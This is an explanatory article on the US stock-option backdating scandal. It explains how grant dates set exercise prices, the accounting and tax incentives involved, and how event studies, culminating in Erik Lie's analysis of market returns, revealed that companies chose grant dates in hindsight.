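# The stock-option backdating scandal and its statistical detection

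## How stock options were priced and why the grant date mattered

In the stock-option backdating scandal, American companies gave executives and other employees options to buy shares, and dated the awards earlier than the day they were made because the share price had been lower then. The scandal became front-page news in March 2006. A year later, about 200 companies were under federal investigation or had restated their earnings, according to *Stock Options*, a report for the US Congress (Bickley and Shorter, 2007). Most of the suspect awards were dated from the late 1990s to the early 2000s. Finance professors found the first broad evidence without seeing any company's papers. They found that, across thousands of awards, share prices tended to fall before the official date and rise after it.

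### What an option pays

An executive stock option is the right to buy a company share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, for a set number of years. The holder usually has to wait a year or more before using it. Erik Lie, a finance professor whose research did much to uncover backdating, told a Senate committee that most executive options expire after exactly ten years (Lie (2006), in *Testimony of Erik Lie*). If the share price rises above the exercise price, the holder can buy at the exercise price and sell at the market price. If it never does, the holder lets the option lapse and loses nothing.

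The Wall Street Journal article that made the matter a scandal, Forelle and Bandler (2006), in *The Perfect Payday*, has a simple example. An executive receives 100,000 options on a day when the share stands at $30, and exercises them when it has reached $50. The gain is

number of options × (share price at exercise − exercise price) = 100,000 × ($50 − $30) = $2 million.

If the award is instead dated one month earlier, when the share stood at $20, the same calculation gives 100,000 × $30, or $3 million, with no improvement in the company's performance or extra work by the executive. Each dollar off the exercise price is worth $100,000 to this executive, provided the share ends up above $30.

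The extra $1 million comes from the other shareholders. When the executive exercises the options, the company hands over 100,000 shares and collects $3 million if the exercise price is $30, but only $2 million if it is $20. The lower price also weakens the incentive that options are supposed to create. If the share price falls from $30 to $25, options with a $30 exercise price pay nothing, as intended, while those with a $20 exercise price still pay $500,000.

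Sums like these mattered because options had become the largest part of many pay packages. Maremont and Forelle (2006) reported in *Bosses' Pay* that options made up less than a quarter of the average chief executive's pay at large US companies in 1992 and more than half by 2001. In 2000, the average chief executive received a salary of $607,000 and options worth about $4.5 million, according to figures compiled by Heron, Lie and Perry (2007) in *On the Use (and Abuse) of Stock Option Grants*.

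An option is "at the money" if its exercise price equals the market price of the share on the day of the award, and "in the money" if the exercise price is lower. Companies mostly granted options at the money, but some defined the market price as that day's closing price, some as the previous day's close, and some as the average of the day's high and low. In about 40,000 grants to top executives between 1996 and 2005, Lie found that the exercise price matched the close on the grant date in 50% of cases and the close on the day before in another 12%. When a company consistently used one of these methods, choosing the grant date also set the exercise price.

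### Who decided on a grant, and when

The board of directors formally held the power to grant options but usually passed the work to a compensation committee. The board adopted an option plan with the basic terms and in most cases put it to the shareholders for approval. The committee then oversaw awards to particular people under the plan. The big stock exchanges began to require a shareholder vote on almost all such plans only in 2003, according to Cox (2006), *Testimony Concerning Options Backdating*. Cox was then chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the share markets. Executives were often more involved in grants than this arrangement implies. Forelle and Bandler describe one chief executive who said that he or the chairman recommended grant dates to the committee, and another whose contract let him pick the day himself.

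An option award has two dates. The grant date is the one the company states, and it normally sets the exercise price. The decision date is the day the people with authority decided on the award and its terms. Companies ordinarily used the same day for both, but Narayanan, Schipani and Seyhun (2007), in *The Economic Impact of Backdating of Executive Stock Options*, knew of no SEC regulation that required this.

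The stated grant date could innocently differ from the date of the actual decision. Committees often approved grants without meeting, by circulating a written consent for each member to sign. Under Delaware law, such a consent takes effect on the day of the last signature, so if a director signed after the date on the document, the stated grant date came before the actual decision. Other boards approved grants orally and left the paperwork for later, or approved a total number of options and let managers divide them up afterwards.

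The SEC's *Letter from Chief Accountant to Lawrence Salva* (2006) distinguishes these cases by when the terms became final. A short delay in completing the paperwork for a settled award had no accounting consequence. But some companies withdrew awards or lowered their exercise prices when the share price fell before the paperwork was complete. The SEC's accounting staff considered that such a company had not finalized any of its awards, including those it had not changed, until the paperwork was done.

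### Why companies granted at the money

A board could simply have given an executive a $20 exercise price when the shares traded at $30, but three sets of rules made that expensive or awkward.

Opinion No. 25 of the Accounting Principles Board (APB 25), which dated from 1972, required a company to compare an option's exercise price with the stock's market price on the "measurement date", the first day on which both the recipient's number of shares and the exercise price were known. The company recorded an expense only if the market price was higher, and only for the difference. If it granted 100,000 options at $20 when the stock traded at $30, the expense was $1 million, which it deducted from its reported earnings in equal parts over the vesting period (the wait before the executive could use the options). If it granted them at $30, it recorded no expense then or later, even though a right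 to buy at today's price for the next ten years is plainly worth something.

Accountants knew the zero charge was odd, and in 1993 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that writes US accounting rules, proposed that companies treat the full estimated value of an option as an expense. It received more than 1,700 letters, most of them hostile, and the Senate passed a resolution condemning the idea. The board settled for disclosure in a footnote to the accounts. It did not require the expense until it issued a new standard in December 2004, so companies could still record no charge throughout the years of the scandal.

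Tax law gave companies a further reason not to grant options in the money. In 1993 Congress added section 162(m) to the tax code, which stopped a public company from deducting more than $1 million a year in pay for its chief executive or any of its four other highest-paid officers. Performance-based pay was exempt. Options could qualify if an independent committee granted them under a shareholder-approved plan that capped the number per person, and if they were not in the money at grant. The reasoning was that an at-the-money option pays only if the share price rises, whereas a discounted one is partly a gift.

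Losing the exemption could cost far more than the tax on the discount. For example, an executive's salary might already use up the $1 million, and the executive might later make $3 million on exercise. The company could deduct the whole $3 million from its taxable income if the options qualified, but none of it otherwise. How the tax authorities would treat a backdated option was at first less certain. In *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, Heron and Lie (2006) knew of no ruling on the point, though they thought backdating went against the spirit of the section.

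Option plans typically stated that the exercise price would be the market price on the day of the award or the day before, so an open discount could breach a document that shareholders had voted on. Many plans also limited the number of options granted in a year, which prevented companies from handing out more options instead. For one class, the incentive stock option, employees who held the shares long enough paid only capital gains tax, when they sold. To qualify for this treatment, an option had to be priced at or above the market price at grant, and the treatment was capped at $100,000 worth of shares per person per year. Because of the cap, most executive options were of the ordinary "non-qualified" kind, so the price condition probably mattered more to rank-and-file staff than to chief executives.

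A false grant date avoided all of this at once. The table compares three ways of awarding the 100,000 options on a day when the share price is $30, for an executive who exercises them when the price is $50.

| | At the money, $30 | Open discount, $20 | False earlier date, $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive's gain | $2 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Expense under APB 25 | None | $1 million | $1 million due, none shown |
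| Exempt from the $1 million limit | Yes, if other conditions hold | No | No, but appears to be |
| Consistent with a plan that requires the market price | Yes | No | No, but appears to be |

The executive gets the gain shown in the middle column, while the company reports the accounting shown in the left-hand column. This is why the measurement date, the day the terms became final, matters so much in the SEC staff's letter. Putting an earlier date on the papers did not change that day, so the $1 million was an expense whether or not the company recorded it.

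A false grant date let a company give an executive extra pay that did not look like extra pay. It offered little advantage in ordinary income tax. With a non-qualified option, the executive pays income tax on the gain at exercise and the company deducts the same amount. A lower exercise price therefore raises the executive's tax bill and cuts the company's, and Heron and Lie point out that the two effects cancel if both face the same tax rate.

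### What outsiders could see before August 2002

Backdating would not have worked if companies had had to announce each grant on the day they made it. Until late August 2002, executives could report an option grant to the SEC on Form 4, which was due by the tenth day of the following month. Many grants qualified instead for Form 5, due 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year. Grants also appeared in the proxy statement, which companies send to shareholders before the annual meeting, but only after the fiscal year had ended.

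If a company's fiscal year was the calendar year and a grant was dated 5 January 2000, Form 4 would have been due on 10 February 2000, but Form 5 not until 14 February 2001, more than thirteen months after the stated date. In December 2000, somebody at the company could have looked back over the year's share prices, seen that the low point was in early January, and dated the grant to that low without missing the Form 5 deadline.

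The reports also did not give the date on which the company decided to make the grant. They gave the stated grant date, and the SEC's records showed when each form arrived. Narayanan and colleagues identify the missing decision date as the basic obstacle to detecting backdating. Still, the reporting lag, which is the time between the stated date and the filing, limits how far a grant could have been backdated. A company must have made its decision by the time it reports the grant, so it cannot have backdated by more days than the lag. From 29 August 2002, the legal maximum for that lag was two business days.

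### Backdating, forward-dating and spring-loading

Backdating means stating a grant date earlier than the decision date, chosen with knowledge of what the price did later. In an example from Narayanan and colleagues, a board awards at-the-money options on 15 April, when the share price is $40. The executive reports the grant date as 15 March, when the price was $30, so the options are $10 in the money from the start. Backdating brings no such gain if the price has been falling.

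In a falling market, an executive could forward-date a grant by waiting after the decision to see how the price moved before fixing the grant date. Suppose the board again decides on 15 April, when the share price is $40. The price drops to $35 by 25 April, and the executive then reports 25 April as the grant date. A company could do something similar openly. The SEC staff's letter describes awards whose terms set the exercise price at the lowest market price in the 30 days after approval. Under the accounting rule, if that low was $35 and the share price was $38 when the 30 days ended, the company had an expense of $3 per option.

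Spring-loading requires no false date. The company grants options shortly before it releases good news, and the share price rises once the news is out. Granting options just after bad news has lowered the price is called bullet-dodging. A company with a fixed grant date could get the same result by changing when it released news, for example by delaying a good announcement until the options had been priced. The terms were not yet settled in 2006. Lie used "forward dating" in his testimony as another name for spring-loading and bullet-dodging, while Narayanan and colleagues used it only for the waiting game.

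Backdating was not illegal in itself. Narayanan and colleagues write that both backdating and forward-dating are legal if the board authorises the practice, the company discloses it fully and the tax reporting is correct. Bickley and Shorter also accept that the motive could be innocent, such as treating recent recruits fairly when the share price is volatile. If the plan permits a discount, and the company tells its shareholders and books the expense, a backdated option differs from other discounted options only in its date. Some legal scholars defended backdating on roughly these grounds, as a committee's choice to grant options in the money.

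That defence is weak because a company that met the conditions lost nearly all the benefit of the false date. Heron and colleagues observe that the companies in the scandal had typically not accounted for the options as in the money and had usually hidden the practice from shareholders. By concealing a discount that would otherwise have been permissible, they overstated their earnings and often also took improper tax deductions and breached their option plans. Lie added that forging documents to support the date was itself a federal offence.

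People disagreed about whether spring-loading was a form of insider trading, in which one party to a deal exploits information that the other lacks. Some argued that nobody is deceived, because the board that grants the options usually knows the coming news as well as the executive does. Others argued that the real counterparty is the shareholders, who do not know the news and whose stake the cheap options dilute. Lie told the Senate that the dispute was unresolved and urged that somebody settle it, because he expected spring-loading to become more prominent once backdating had ended.

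## The first explanations of well-timed grants, 1997 to 2004

More than ten years before the scandal, researchers noticed that executives' options were suspiciously well timed. They first attributed the timing to spring-loading, or to executives holding back good news until their options were priced. David Yermack of New York University had circulated findings by 1995, according to CNNMoney (2006), and other finance and accounting scholars soon began studying the subject.

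In 1992 the SEC began requiring proxy statements to give details of each grant to a top executive. Companies did not have to include the grant date, but they did include the expiry date. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) described how to work out the grant date from the expiry date. Options normally last a whole number of years, so if an option expires on 10 February 2003 and the company lists it among its grants for 1993, the grant date is presumably 10 February 1993.

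### How an event study works

Share prices move every day for reasons unrelated to stock options. An event study is the standard way to remove those movements and see what remains around a particular kind of event.

The researcher starts by lining up the grants, labeling each grant date day 0, the trading day before it day −1, and the trading day after it day +1. A grant from March 1993 and another from August 1994 then both fall on day 0.

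Next comes an estimate of how each share normally moves. Lie took the year ending 50 days before the grant, so that price movements close to the grant could not affect the estimate, and used a model by the economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French. It relates a share's daily return to three market-wide factors:

predicted return = a + b × (market return) + s × (return on small companies − return on large ones) + h × (return on "value" shares − return on "growth" shares)

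Value shares are cheap relative to the company's book assets, and growth shares are expensive. (Strictly, the model subtracts the interest rate on safe government debt from both the share's return and the market's return, but this rate is tiny over a day.) The researcher estimates a, b, s and h for each share using data from the estimation year, then puts in the factors' actual values on the days around the grant to predict the return the share would have had if it had behaved as usual. The abnormal return is the actual return minus this predicted return. Finally, the researcher averages the abnormal returns across all grants for each day and adds up the daily averages over time.

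This example uses invented numbers, two grants and only the market factor. In the estimation year, share A moved 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, and share B moved 0.5%. The market returned −1.0%, +0.4% and +1.0% on the three days around A's grant, and +0.8%, −0.4% and +0.6% on the three days around B's grant, which fell in a different month. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Day | Share A: actual − predicted | Share B: actual − predicted | Average abnormal return | Running total |
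|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.5 − (−1.5) = −2.0 | −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 | 0.3 | −1.2 |
| +1 | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2.0 | 1.3 − 0.3 = 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If the exercise price is the closing price on day 0, the 1.5% rise afterwards is a gain for the option holder. The total for the three days is only 0.3% because it also includes the earlier fall. Researchers therefore look at the days before and after the grant separately.

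Averaging across many grants makes small effects detectable. Suppose (another invented figure) that abnormal returns over 50 days have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across companies. An abnormal return of 2% at one company could then easily be chance. For the average of 620 independent grants, though, the standard error is 15 ÷ √620, or about 0.6 points, so an average of 2% is more than three standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce. An event study can therefore show that grants in general are well timed and still provide almost no evidence about any one company.

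### Moving the grant or moving the news

In *Secret Compensation*, a law article that reviewed the research, Anabtawi (2004) explained how to tell whether executives were timing the grants or the news. If they time the grants, the stock price should rise after grants without a fixed date, but not after those made on the same date each year. If they time the news, the price should also rise after fixed-date grants, because executives know well in advance which day's price will matter. Bad news should then cluster before the grant and good news after it.

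Yermack (1997), in *Good Timing*, argued that executives changed the timing of their option grants. He studied 620 grants to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Returns were normal before the grants, but over the next 50 trading days the shares beat the market by more than 2% on average. According to Anabtawi, the shares then kept that gain, which matters because a brief rise would be gone before the executives could exercise their options.

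Two other findings suggested that chief executives influenced the timing of grants. The pattern of quarterly earnings announcements was consistent with grants being made shortly before good news, and abnormal returns were larger where the chief executive had more influence over the body that made the grants. In an earlier draft covering 591 grants, Yermack (1995) also reported signs that grants were delayed until bad news was out.

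Yermack then considered other explanations for the same result. Companies kept the grants secret for many months, and he found no unusual trading around the grant dates. Both facts counted against the idea that investors had heard about the grants, taken them as a good sign and bought shares. He also doubted that boards timed the grants on purpose, to reward a chief executive who had produced good news or to strengthen the incentive. He thought this a blunt way to motivate anyone, and of doubtful legality, and he found no evidence that companies were aiming for the exercise price that would give the best incentive. In a working-paper version, Yermack (1996) also rejected insider trading and the possibility that companies had shifted their announcements.

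Anabtawi's test with predictable grants was less clear-cut. It counted a grant as predictable if the company had made one in each of the two years, eleven to thirteen months apart. Prices rose significantly after both kinds of grant, but more after the unpredictable ones. Anabtawi concluded that executives were timing both grants and news, and that timing the grant worked better. But the eleven-to-thirteen-month range is wide enough that companies could have shifted the dates of some "predictable" grants considerably.

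David Aboody of UCLA and Ron Kasznik of Stanford tried to rule out that possibility in *CEO stock option awards and the timing of corporate voluntary disclosures* (2000). They examined 2,039 grants made from 1992 to 1996 by 572 companies with regular schedules, counting a grant as scheduled if it came within a week of the same date the year before. Abnormal returns were statistically indistinguishable from zero before these grants but came to almost 2% over the following 30 days. If nobody had chosen the grant dates, this pattern implied that someone was managing the companies' news.

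Aboody and Kasznik also had more direct evidence, from the news itself. Analysts' earnings forecasts changed around the grants in the way the two had expected, and so did companies' forecasts of their own earnings. Buell (1999), in an article for Stanford's business school, quoted Kasznik as saying that companies were more likely to disclose bad news before the grant and tended to save good news for afterwards. The incentive was modest. Each dollar off the exercise price added about 68 cents to the value of an option (less than a dollar, since an option may never pay out), or $44,200 on an average grant of 65,000 options. The gain was especially high when the grant came before an earnings announcement, and Kasznik suggested that companies schedule grants after their quarterly announcements.

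The claim that executives rushed out bad news before grants has weaker support than the rest of this account. If they had, prices should have dropped before the grants, but on average they did not drop measurably. The price evidence fits executives delaying good news, while the claim about bad news depends mostly on the forecasts. Still, executives do seem to manage prices ahead of fixed grants. *Right on Schedule* (2018) found that prices fell before these grants and rose after them at companies that had moved to fixed schedules after the scandal.

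Aboody and Kasznik repeated their tests on 1,402 unscheduled grants. Stock prices fell significantly before these grants and rose significantly after them, but the tests showed no sign that executives had managed their disclosures. Aboody and Kasznik therefore concluded that the companies had timed the grants around the news.

In *Stock price decreases prior to executive stock option grants* (2001), Keith Chauvin and Catherine Shenoy analysed an older set of 783 grants to chief executives, which Lie dates to between 1981 and 1992. They found a significant abnormal fall in stock prices in the ten days before the grant. They thought executives were managing the flow of inside information to push the exercise price down, which could let them profit without trading any shares. The fall was steeper for scheduled grants than for the whole sample, which makes sense if executives need to know the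 date in advance to prepare for it.

According to Lie, Chauvin and Shenoy found little evidence that stock prices rose after the grants. Heron and Lie later listed Chauvin and Shenoy's paper among those that had found unusually high returns after grants, which is hard to reconcile with Lie's earlier account.

### Why the findings seemed to conflict

| | Yermack | Aboody and Kasznik | Chauvin and Shenoy |
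|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 620 | 2,039, all scheduled | 783 |
| Period | 1992–1994 | 1992–1996 | 1981–1992 |
| Abnormal return before the grant | None | None detectable | Negative over 10 days |
| Abnormal return after the grant | More than 2% over 50 trading days | Almost 2% over 30 days | Little |
| Proposed explanation | Executives moved grants ahead of good news | Executives moved news around fixed grants | Executives managed news before grants |

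Some of the conflict is only apparent. An executive who rushes out bad news before a grant gets a lower exercise price even if the share never recovers, because the news would otherwise have come out after the options had been priced at the old, higher level. The share price then falls before the grant but need not rise afterwards. If the executive instead delays good news until after the grant, the price can rise without having fallen first. Chauvin and Shenoy could therefore have been detecting rushed bad news, and Aboody and Kasznik delayed good news.

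The period probably matters as well. Lie studied grants from 1992 to 2002 and found that the pattern was vague in the early years and very strong in the last four. He suggested that this could explain why Yermack saw no fall before grants and why Chauvin and Shenoy saw little evidence of a rise after them. The explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because a weaker effect should be weaker on both sides of the grant. Chance differences between the samples would also be needed for the fall to be absent in one study and the rise nearly absent in the other.

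Differences in data and method may explain the rest of the difference in results. Yermack, like Aboody and Kasznik, collected grants from yearly proxy statements. Chauvin and Shenoy used reports on past years that companies supplied shortly after the reporting rules changed in May 1991, and Lie warned that the companies in such a sample might not be typical. Anabtawi points out that Chauvin and Shenoy also used a different market index from Yermack's. A share can look worse both before and after the grant when measured against a faster-rising index, and their results differ from Yermack's in that direction. Nobody seems to have tested whether the index was responsible.

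### The date that nobody questioned

The three sets of researchers disagreed, but they all took the company's grant date as the day of the grant. Their method needs a day 0 and cannot check that it is the right one. Comparing the exercise price with the share price on the inferred date would not reveal a false date either, because somebody who picks a date after the fact also takes the price from that date, so the two match.

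The results also gave little reason to suspect backdating. Suppose a share stood at $30 on 1 March and rose to $36 by 1 April on strong earnings. A chief executive who knew about the earnings might have pressed for a grant on 1 March, or the committee might have met on 1 April and written 1 March on the papers. In both cases the stated date is 1 March, the good news comes after it and the abnormal returns are identical. Yermack's evidence from earnings announcements therefore could not distinguish between the two. He ruled out a reaction by investors because the grants were still secret, but that secrecy would also have given a company months to choose the date.

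Inside knowledge was a natural explanation for well-timed grants, since nobody doubted that executives had it. Researchers interpreted other evidence in the same way. Anabtawi describes work by Sandra Callaghan and colleagues on 236 cases from 1992 to 1997 in which companies "repriced" options, lowering the exercise price after the share price had fallen. Share prices fell for several months before the repricing and rose after it. Callaghan and colleagues concluded that managers tended to reprice just as the share price reached its low, and they thought this was unlikely to be chance. In March 2004, Anabtawi still set out only two theories of the evidence on grants, timing the grant around news and timing the news around the grant, and devoted most of a long article to whether well-timed grants amounted to insider trading.

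Later that year, Lie proposed that companies might be choosing grant dates afterwards, and he noted that abnormal returns alone could not show whether they were.

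## Erik Lie's 2005 evidence that dates were chosen afterwards

Erik Lie had studied share buybacks for years before he looked at option grants. Stecklow (2006) reports in *Options Study Becomes Required Reading* that Lie first tried to show that options led executives to take more risk, failed, and turned to the timing of grants. According to Ritter (2008) in *Forensic Finance*, Lie noticed that executives seemed able to predict the return on the whole stock market in the week after a grant, which undisclosed good news about their own companies could not explain. Lie came to suspect that somebody was choosing the dates after seeing the prices, and he published his evidence in *Management Science* in May 2005.

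### The grants and their dates

Lie took his data from ExecuComp, a Standard & Poor's database of pay disclosures by more than 2,000 large companies. It listed 11,949 grants to chief executives for the fiscal years 1992 to 2002. He dropped 700 that lacked data or were special cases such as repricings. For the rest, he inferred the grant date from the expiry date, then compared the exercise price with the closing prices within two days of that date. If one matched, he took that day as the exact grant date. This left 5,977 grants.

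Almost half the grants did not match a closing price, and Lie was not sure why. Some companies may have set the exercise price in another way, some inferred dates may have been off by more than two days, and the database had mistakes in its adjustments for share splits. Losing these grants does not obviously favor his hypothesis, because a genuine grant date is as likely to match its closing price as one picked later.

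Like Aboody and Kasznik, Lie classified a grant as scheduled if it came within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's grant. He classified it as unscheduled if it fell outside that window or if the executive had received no options the year before. If the database had no information on the previous year, he left the grant unclassified. This gave him 1,668 unscheduled grants, 1,426 scheduled and 2,883 unclassified. Companies with scheduled grants were more profitable and larger than those with unscheduled grants, with average assets of $9.7 billion against $5.8 billion, so a simple comparison of the two groups could partly reflect differences between the companies.

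### The V-shaped pattern

In the 30 trading days before an unscheduled grant, the average abnormal return was about −3%, with most of the decline in the last ten days. It was about 2% in the ten days after the grant and almost another 2% in the twenty days after that. On a chart, the running total forms a V with its point on the grant date. Scheduled grants showed the same shape, but with a fall and rise of only about 1% each. The unclassified grants looked much like the unscheduled ones, which suggested to Lie that most of them were unscheduled too.

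The V deepened over the years, though Lie had only 113 unscheduled grants from the earliest period. Heron and Lie later examined 1,647 grants from the end of the period, between January 2000 and 28 August 2002, excluding those on a tight yearly schedule. They found abnormal returns of −5.61% over the 30 days up to the grant and 3.67% over the 30 days after it.

Lie thought executives were getting better at timing, or bolder. Yermack's 1997 paper had evidently not deterred them, and Lie remarked that it might even have encouraged them. Volatile share prices may also have contributed. Heron and Lie point out, in discussing small companies, that backdating is more profitable when a share's returns are more volatile. Prices swung widely during the dot-com boom and bust, so the V could have deepened even if no more companies were picking dates than before.

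### Why a date picked afterwards produces a V

Suppose a share closes at $30 and then rises or falls by $1 each day on the toss of a fair coin, so nobody can forecast the price. After the third close, the company looks back and dates a grant to the day with the lowest close, or the earlier day if two tie. The four possible price paths are equally likely.

| Closing prices | Day chosen | Change on the chosen day | Change on the next day |
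|---|---|---|---|
| $30, $31, $32 | First | 0 on average | +$1 |
| $30, $31, $30 | First | 0 on average | +$1 |
| $30, $29, $30 | Second | −$1 | +$1 |
| $30, $29, $28 | Third | −$1 | 0 on average |
| Average | | −$0.50 | +$0.75 |

Changes outside the three days average zero because they played no part in the choice of date. If the date had been fixed in advance, both columns would average zero. With the date chosen afterwards, the price falls on average before the chosen day and rises after it, even though every movement was decided by a coin toss. With more days to choose from, the lowest price is further below the rest and the V is deeper.

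In *Twenty years ago, my research exposed one of the biggest corporate scandals*, Lie (2025) compared backdating to the late-trading scandal in mutual funds. Favored clients had bought into funds late in the evening at the price from the end of the trading day. They could use what they had learned since the close, so they needed no skill at prediction.

### The argument from market returns

An executive with inside knowledge could produce the same V-shaped pattern in abnormal returns by asking for a grant after bad news and before good news. Lie therefore examined predicted returns, the market-driven part of stock returns that event studies normally subtract and ignore.

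1. Executives learn things about their own companies before investors do, so they may foresee some company-specific price movements.
2. They have no such advantage in foreseeing where the whole market will go over the next few days.
3. If they time grants by foresight alone, predicted returns around the grants should be normal, however unusual the abnormal returns are.
4. Someone who picks a past date for its low price does not care why the price was low. Often the whole market was low that day, so predicted returns should be unusually low before the chosen date and unusually high after it.
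5. Around unscheduled grants, predicted returns were in fact low before and high after.

It follows that somebody set at least some of the dates in hindsight.

*The Dating Game* (Narayanan and Seyhun, 2008) reports evidence of forward-dating as well as backdating. A company that forward-dates states a grant date later than the decision, but it still chooses that date from prices it has already seen. The market would show the same dip and recovery in either case, so Lie's argument does not establish whether the stated date came before or after the decision.

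Ritter thinks Lie would have made a stronger case by showing raw returns, the share's actual price changes. A company looking for a low exercise price picks the lowest actual price, so subtracting the market's part from the returns hides some of the effect. According to Ritter, a referee had insisted on the three-factor model. Raw returns would have made the V more striking, but they mix company news with market movements. To rule out inside knowledge, Lie still needed to look at the market's part separately.

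### Comparing grant dates with random dates

Predicted returns are usually positive, because shares tend to rise, and they vary with the year and the season, so zero is the wrong benchmark for a normal return. For each grant, Lie used five random dates for the same company as controls, each between one and six months before or after the grant. Comparing each company with itself largely removed the effect of lasting differences between companies.

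He then ran a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other variables. The outcome was whether a date was a real grant date or a control:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + sum of (b × abnormal return) + sum of (c × predicted return) + month effect

Here p is the probability that the date is real. Each sum covers eight periods, from 30 days before the date to 30 days after it, and each period has its own b or c. The month effect accounts for grants bunching in some months, when returns may also be unusual. A negative c before the date and a positive c after it would mean that real grants tended to come after weak market-driven returns and before strong ones.

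For unscheduled grants, the coefficient on the predicted return was −3.625 for the two days before (p = 0.002) and 3.545 for the two days after (p = 0.003). If predicted returns were unrelated to grant dates, coefficients that far from zero would occur by chance only two or three times in a thousand. The coefficients for the other six periods were smaller, but all had the expected sign.

The effect of any one market movement is slight. Take a date on which the predicted return was 2 percentage points below normal over the two days before and 2 points above normal over the two days after. The log odds rise by

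3.625 × 0.02 + 3.545 × 0.02 = 0.143,

which multiplies the odds by about 1.15. One date in six in the data is a real grant, so an otherwise typical date would go from a 16.7% chance of being real to about 18.8%.

The low returns before the grant are the weaker half of the evidence. A board could see the market drop and grant options the next day, without hindsight. Lie replied that executives would gain nothing from this timing unless they had foreseen the drop or knew that it would reverse. But people sometimes do things that bring them no gain, and an executive who merely hoped for a rebound might well have asked for a grant.

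The high returns afterwards are harder to explain in this way. The regression also includes the returns before each date, so it allows for any general tendency of the market to bounce back after a fall. Lie considered the coefficient for the two days after the grant the most informative and estimated it year by year. It was positive in eight of nine years for unscheduled grants and in all eleven for unclassified ones. If there were no effect and each year's sign were a coin toss, the probability of eleven positives out of eleven would be 1 in 2,048. Yet only one of the twenty yearly estimates, for unscheduled grants in 2001, was significant at the 1% level, so the test needs a large sample.

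The regression also requires grants spread over many days, because all companies share one market. If fifty companies make grants on the same day and the market happens to rise the next, the regression counts that one chance rise fifty times. Lie found 576 unscheduled grants that shared a date with another. In 100 simulations with random dates, the average was 502 and the maximum 539. He judged the excess too small to be a major problem, and some of it arises because real grants cluster in certain months. However, he did not count grants made a day or two apart, whose return periods also overlap, so the true p-values may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

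### Grants close to an anniversary

A company cannot backdate a grant whose date it fixed long before, so predicted returns around scheduled grants should be normal. At first, however, the coefficient for the two days after scheduled grants was 4.538 (p = 0.005), even higher than for unscheduled ones. Lie suspected that his definition of a scheduled grant, which allowed a week on either side of the anniversary, was too loose. It gave companies two weeks of prices to choose from, and some unscheduled grants would fall in that window by chance. He therefore separated the grants made within one day of the anniversary from the rest.

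The table gives the coefficients for the two days on either side of the grant, with p-values in brackets.

| | Unscheduled | Unclassified | Scheduled, within a day | Scheduled, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted return before | −3.625 (0.002) | −1.087 (0.268) | 0.106 (0.967) | −5.193 (0.025) |
| Predicted return after | 3.545 (0.003) | 4.423 (<0.001) | 4.468 (0.072) | 5.727 (0.010) |
| Abnormal return before | −2.417 (<0.001) | −3.271 (<0.001) | 0.158 (0.900) | −1.751 (0.119) |
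| Abnormal return after | 5.322 (<0.001) | 5.606 (<0.001) | −0.552 (0.646) | 6.886 (<0.001) |

For grants within a day of the anniversary, none of the coefficients on predicted returns differed significantly from zero in any period. Lie took this as support for backdating. For the days after the grant, this support is weak. The coefficient of 4.468 is larger than the one for unscheduled grants, but it is not significant because the group of roughly 680 grants is too small for a precise estimate. The true effect could easily be zero or as large as the one around unscheduled grants.

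The result for abnormal returns is much clearer. Their coefficient for the two days after the grant is 6.886 for the loosely scheduled grants and slightly below zero for the tightly scheduled ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Heron and Lie similarly found that, for tightly scheduled grants from January 2000 to August 2002, the only significant abnormal return in the days around the grant was −0.6% on the grant date.

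This casts doubt on some of Aboody and Kasznik's evidence that executives managed the news around fixed grants. Their study used the one-week definition, which Heron and Lie argue leaves ample room for backdating. Part of the rise that Aboody and Kasznik measured may therefore have come from backdating. Backdating could even explain why forecasts worsened before the grants and improved after them, because a share price is often lowest between bad news and good. However, Aboody and Kasznik saw no sign of managed news around unscheduled grants, where backdating is easiest.

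### Could executives have foreseen the market?

Lie's argument assumes that executives cannot predict short-term market movements, which he admitted he could not prove. He cited a 2001 study by Lakonishok and Lee, which found that the market did better in the long run after insiders bought shares in their own companies, but he knew of no such evidence for days or weeks. Heron and Lie listed further studies suggesting that some executives can forecast the market, and conceded that Lie's results did not rule out grants timed to come just before an upswing.

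However, a long-range sense that shares were cheap would not produce the pattern Lie found. Grants timed that way should be followed by higher market returns over many months, but the coefficients in Lie's regression are largest in the two days on either side of the grant and change sign at the grant date. To achieve that by foresight, executives would have had to know almost to the day when a fall in the market would end and get a compensation committee to act at that moment, and anyone who could predict the market that precisely could have made far more by trading.

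Even so, many academics found backdating hard to believe. Several finance journals rejected Lie's paper, according to Ritter, and referees of the follow-up studies doubted that anything so egregious was happening. Narayanan and Seyhun got a similar reaction in early 2005, although they had used raw returns. Yermack told Stecklow that he did not believe it at first because "the whole idea was so sinister."

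### What the evidence left open

Lie was unsure whether backdating broke any rule. The option plans he had read did not explicitly prohibit a grant date earlier than the decision. Three pay experts told him they knew of such cases. One said the company had usually promised the options earlier, perhaps in an employment agreement, and formally granted them later. Another had sat on a compensation committee that once or twice had to ratify an internal decision to award options with a past date.

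These innocent cases do not explain the V, because a company that records the date of an earlier promise has no reason to land on a low price, and its share price is about as likely to fall afterwards as to rise. Lie had become firmer on the legal question by September 2006, when he told the Senate that undisclosed backdating violated any plan requiring grants at fair market value. The SEC had already taken a position in its June 2003 complaint against Peregrine Systems, which Heron and Lie describe. Peregrine's plan administrator allegedly looked back between quarterly board meetings for the day with the lowest share price. The SEC treated this as financial fraud because Peregrine had left about $90 million of expense out of its accounts.

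Lie also warned that his test might be useless for identifying particular companies, and wrote that proving the practice in an individual case was "difficult, if not impossible". This is because, in the regression, even a helpful market movement on both sides of a grant barely changes the odds for that one date. He tried to ask a few companies about their grant dates but could not get past the secretaries. Repeated grants at low prices provide more evidence about a company than a single grant does. Ritter reports that Lie later gave the Wall Street Journal names.

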